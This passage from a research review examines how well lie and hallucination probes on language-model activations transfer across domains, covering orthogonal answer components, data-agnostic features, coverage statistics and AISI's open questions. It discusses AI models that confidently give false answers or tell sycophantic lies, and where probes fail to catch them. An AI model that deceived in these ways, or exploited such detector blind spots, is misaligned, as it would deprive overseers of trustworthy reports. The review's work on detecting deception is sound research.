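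A method similar to erasure has had better results. *When Answers Stray from Questions* (2026) splits activations into components related to the question and the answer, and uses a component of the answer that is orthogonal to the question. On biomedical questions, detectors trained on three general question sets beat the strongest detector based on ordinary answer activations by more than 10 AUROC points in all four models tested. The method also changes the probe's inputs in other ways, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from removing domain information. *TruthPrInt* (2025) instead aligns the main directions of variation in the training and test activations, and reports better transfer between models that describe images.

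### Adding features that do not depend on the subject

Ha and Vo tried to improve transfer by giving the probe four or five extra "data-agnostic" features, which have the same meaning whatever the question is about. These included the probabilities the model gave to its answer and the entropy of its output, which is high when the probability is spread over many possible outputs.

Accuracy on new datasets rose in 33 of 36 comparisons. The average change in AUROC varied considerably:

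| Model | Multiple-choice questions | Short answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | +0.006 | +0.058 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.025 | +0.040 |

The largest gains were above 0.11, but some scores fell. For example, the score on a commonsense test fell from 0.534 to 0.514 for a forest trained on reading-comprehension questions. Ha and Vo found that some forests gave the added features too little weight compared with the 4,096 activations. Keeping only the 300 activations most correlated with the labels did not consistently fix this.

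The main comparison has no baseline that uses the added features alone, so the improvement may come entirely from the model's output. The method would still be useful for finding honest mistakes, but less so for detecting a model that confidently gives false answers, because that model's output probabilities would look normal.

Other researchers have replaced the raw activations with measures of how they change. *ICR Probe* (2025) tracks updates between layers and reports an average AUROC drop of 8.61% on new datasets, compared with 10.18% for a standard neural-network probe. *Beyond In-Domain Detection* (2026) uses signs of instability in the model's reasoning and reports that they stay reliable where trained probes degrade.

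### Known and unknown domains

Ying and colleagues are right that poor transfer does not disprove a general direction. Yoo and Skapars' probes, for example, improved greatly when restricted to certain components of the same training data. This gives researchers a reason to keep looking for better penalties.

For someone who has to rely on a probe, the range of domains it was trained and tested on matters more than whether one direction of truth exists. A designer who tested a probe on only the five types of truth would have seen good transfer between all of them, but the probe's AUROC on sycophantic lies would have been about 0.55. Training on sycophantic lies fixes that failure, but the designer first has to think of collecting them.

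More domains provide more evidence. If a probe fails in a share f of all the domains that matter, the chance that it works in k domains drawn at random is (1 − f)ᵏ. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper limit on f of 45% after five successes and 7% after 41. But hard questions differ from a random sample because people can't label them, and this difference may be what makes a probe fail. Ying and colleagues therefore recommend training on the most varied data possible while remembering that "coverage is never guaranteed".

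AISI's *Interpretability*, part of the research agenda of the UK's AI Security Institute, lists a related question as unsolved: whether there are "universal lying mechanisms" that a system would have to use to deceive. If they existed, a probe for them could detect new kinds of deception without examples of each. Another question in the agenda is whether current probes detect what a model believes or what it thinks the user believes.
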